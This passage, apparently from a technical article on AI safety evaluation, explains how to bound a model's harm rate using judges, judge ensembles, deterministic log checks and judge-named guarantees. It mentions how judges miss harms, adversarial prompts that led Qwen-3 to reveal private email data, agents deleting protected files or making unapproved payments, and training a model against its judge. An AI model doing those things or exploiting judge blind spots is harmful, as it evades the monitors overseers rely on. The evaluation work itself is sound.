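Using a group of judges can also reduce m if a flag from any one of them counts, because the group then misses only the harmful responses that every judge misses. In the earlier overlap example, the two judges together caught 440 of the 1,000 harmful responses, so m falls from 8 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁶. But the false positives of both judges count towards p, which makes the bound harder to prove.

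Evaluators often combine judges in the opposite way, to reduce false positives. Feng, Shen and colleagues gave two judges different prompts for the toxic comments and counted a flag only when both agreed. They report that this improved both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. But this rule can't catch anything that either judge misses, so any gain in sensitivity must have another cause, such as differences between the judges they compared. Requiring agreement moves probability from t to m, which is the unsafe direction for an upper bound on harm.

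Similar judges also miss many of the same outputs, so the number of judges matters less than how differently they work. A classifier that reads text, a program that runs generated code, and a specialist who checks chemical procedures are unlikely to fail on all the same outputs. But evaluators can't calculate the group's m from the individual error rates without knowing how the errors overlap.

### Narrow events that a program can check

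A program can detect some harms from a system's logs, without anyone having to interpret text. Examples include an AI agent deleting a protected file, sending money to an unapproved account or posting a password. A program can also check for leaks of particular data. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for describing the prompts and behaviour that a certificate should cover. For one privacy test, they used a deterministic verifier instead of a learned judge and found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a set of adversarial prompts.

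A program that checks logs for the event as stated has few false positives or misses if the program is correct and the logs are complete. This removes most of the uncertainty about the judge, so the evaluator can use very small values of ε without millions of human labels.

The drawback is that the event is narrower. A program that searches for an exact email address will miss one that the model spells out in words, and a log of deleted files won't show that the agent gave a user dangerous advice. If the evaluator wants a bound on all harm, any harm outside the narrow event is part of m. Narrow guarantees are therefore most useful when someone cares about that event for its own sake, as a bank cares about unauthorised payments.

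### Guarantees that name the judge

An evaluator can also state the guarantee as a claim about how often the judge flags responses, which can be true even if the judge is wrong about which ones are harmful. The evaluator would specify the target model, the prompts and the sampling settings, along with the judge's exact version, instructions and cutoff, and then report, for example, that with 95% confidence the judge flags fewer than one response in a million.

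Naming the judge's version matters because an update to the judge changes the event. A company that uses a judge through an online service may find that p has halved when only the judge has changed. If the evaluator keeps the original responses, other people can check the result with the same judge and rescore the responses when someone discovers a blind spot in it. They can also compare versions of the target model, though a fall in p is weak evidence of greater safety if the developer trained the newer version against that judge.

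Readers will still want to know about harm, so the evaluator should report what is known about m next to the bound on p. Suppose the only evidence on m is the earlier 95% limit of about 0.015, from 200 unflagged responses that people read and found harmless. Adding the two limits gives π ≤ 0.015001, with at least 90% confidence. Nearly all of that bound comes from the limit on m, so a tighter bound on p would hardly change it.
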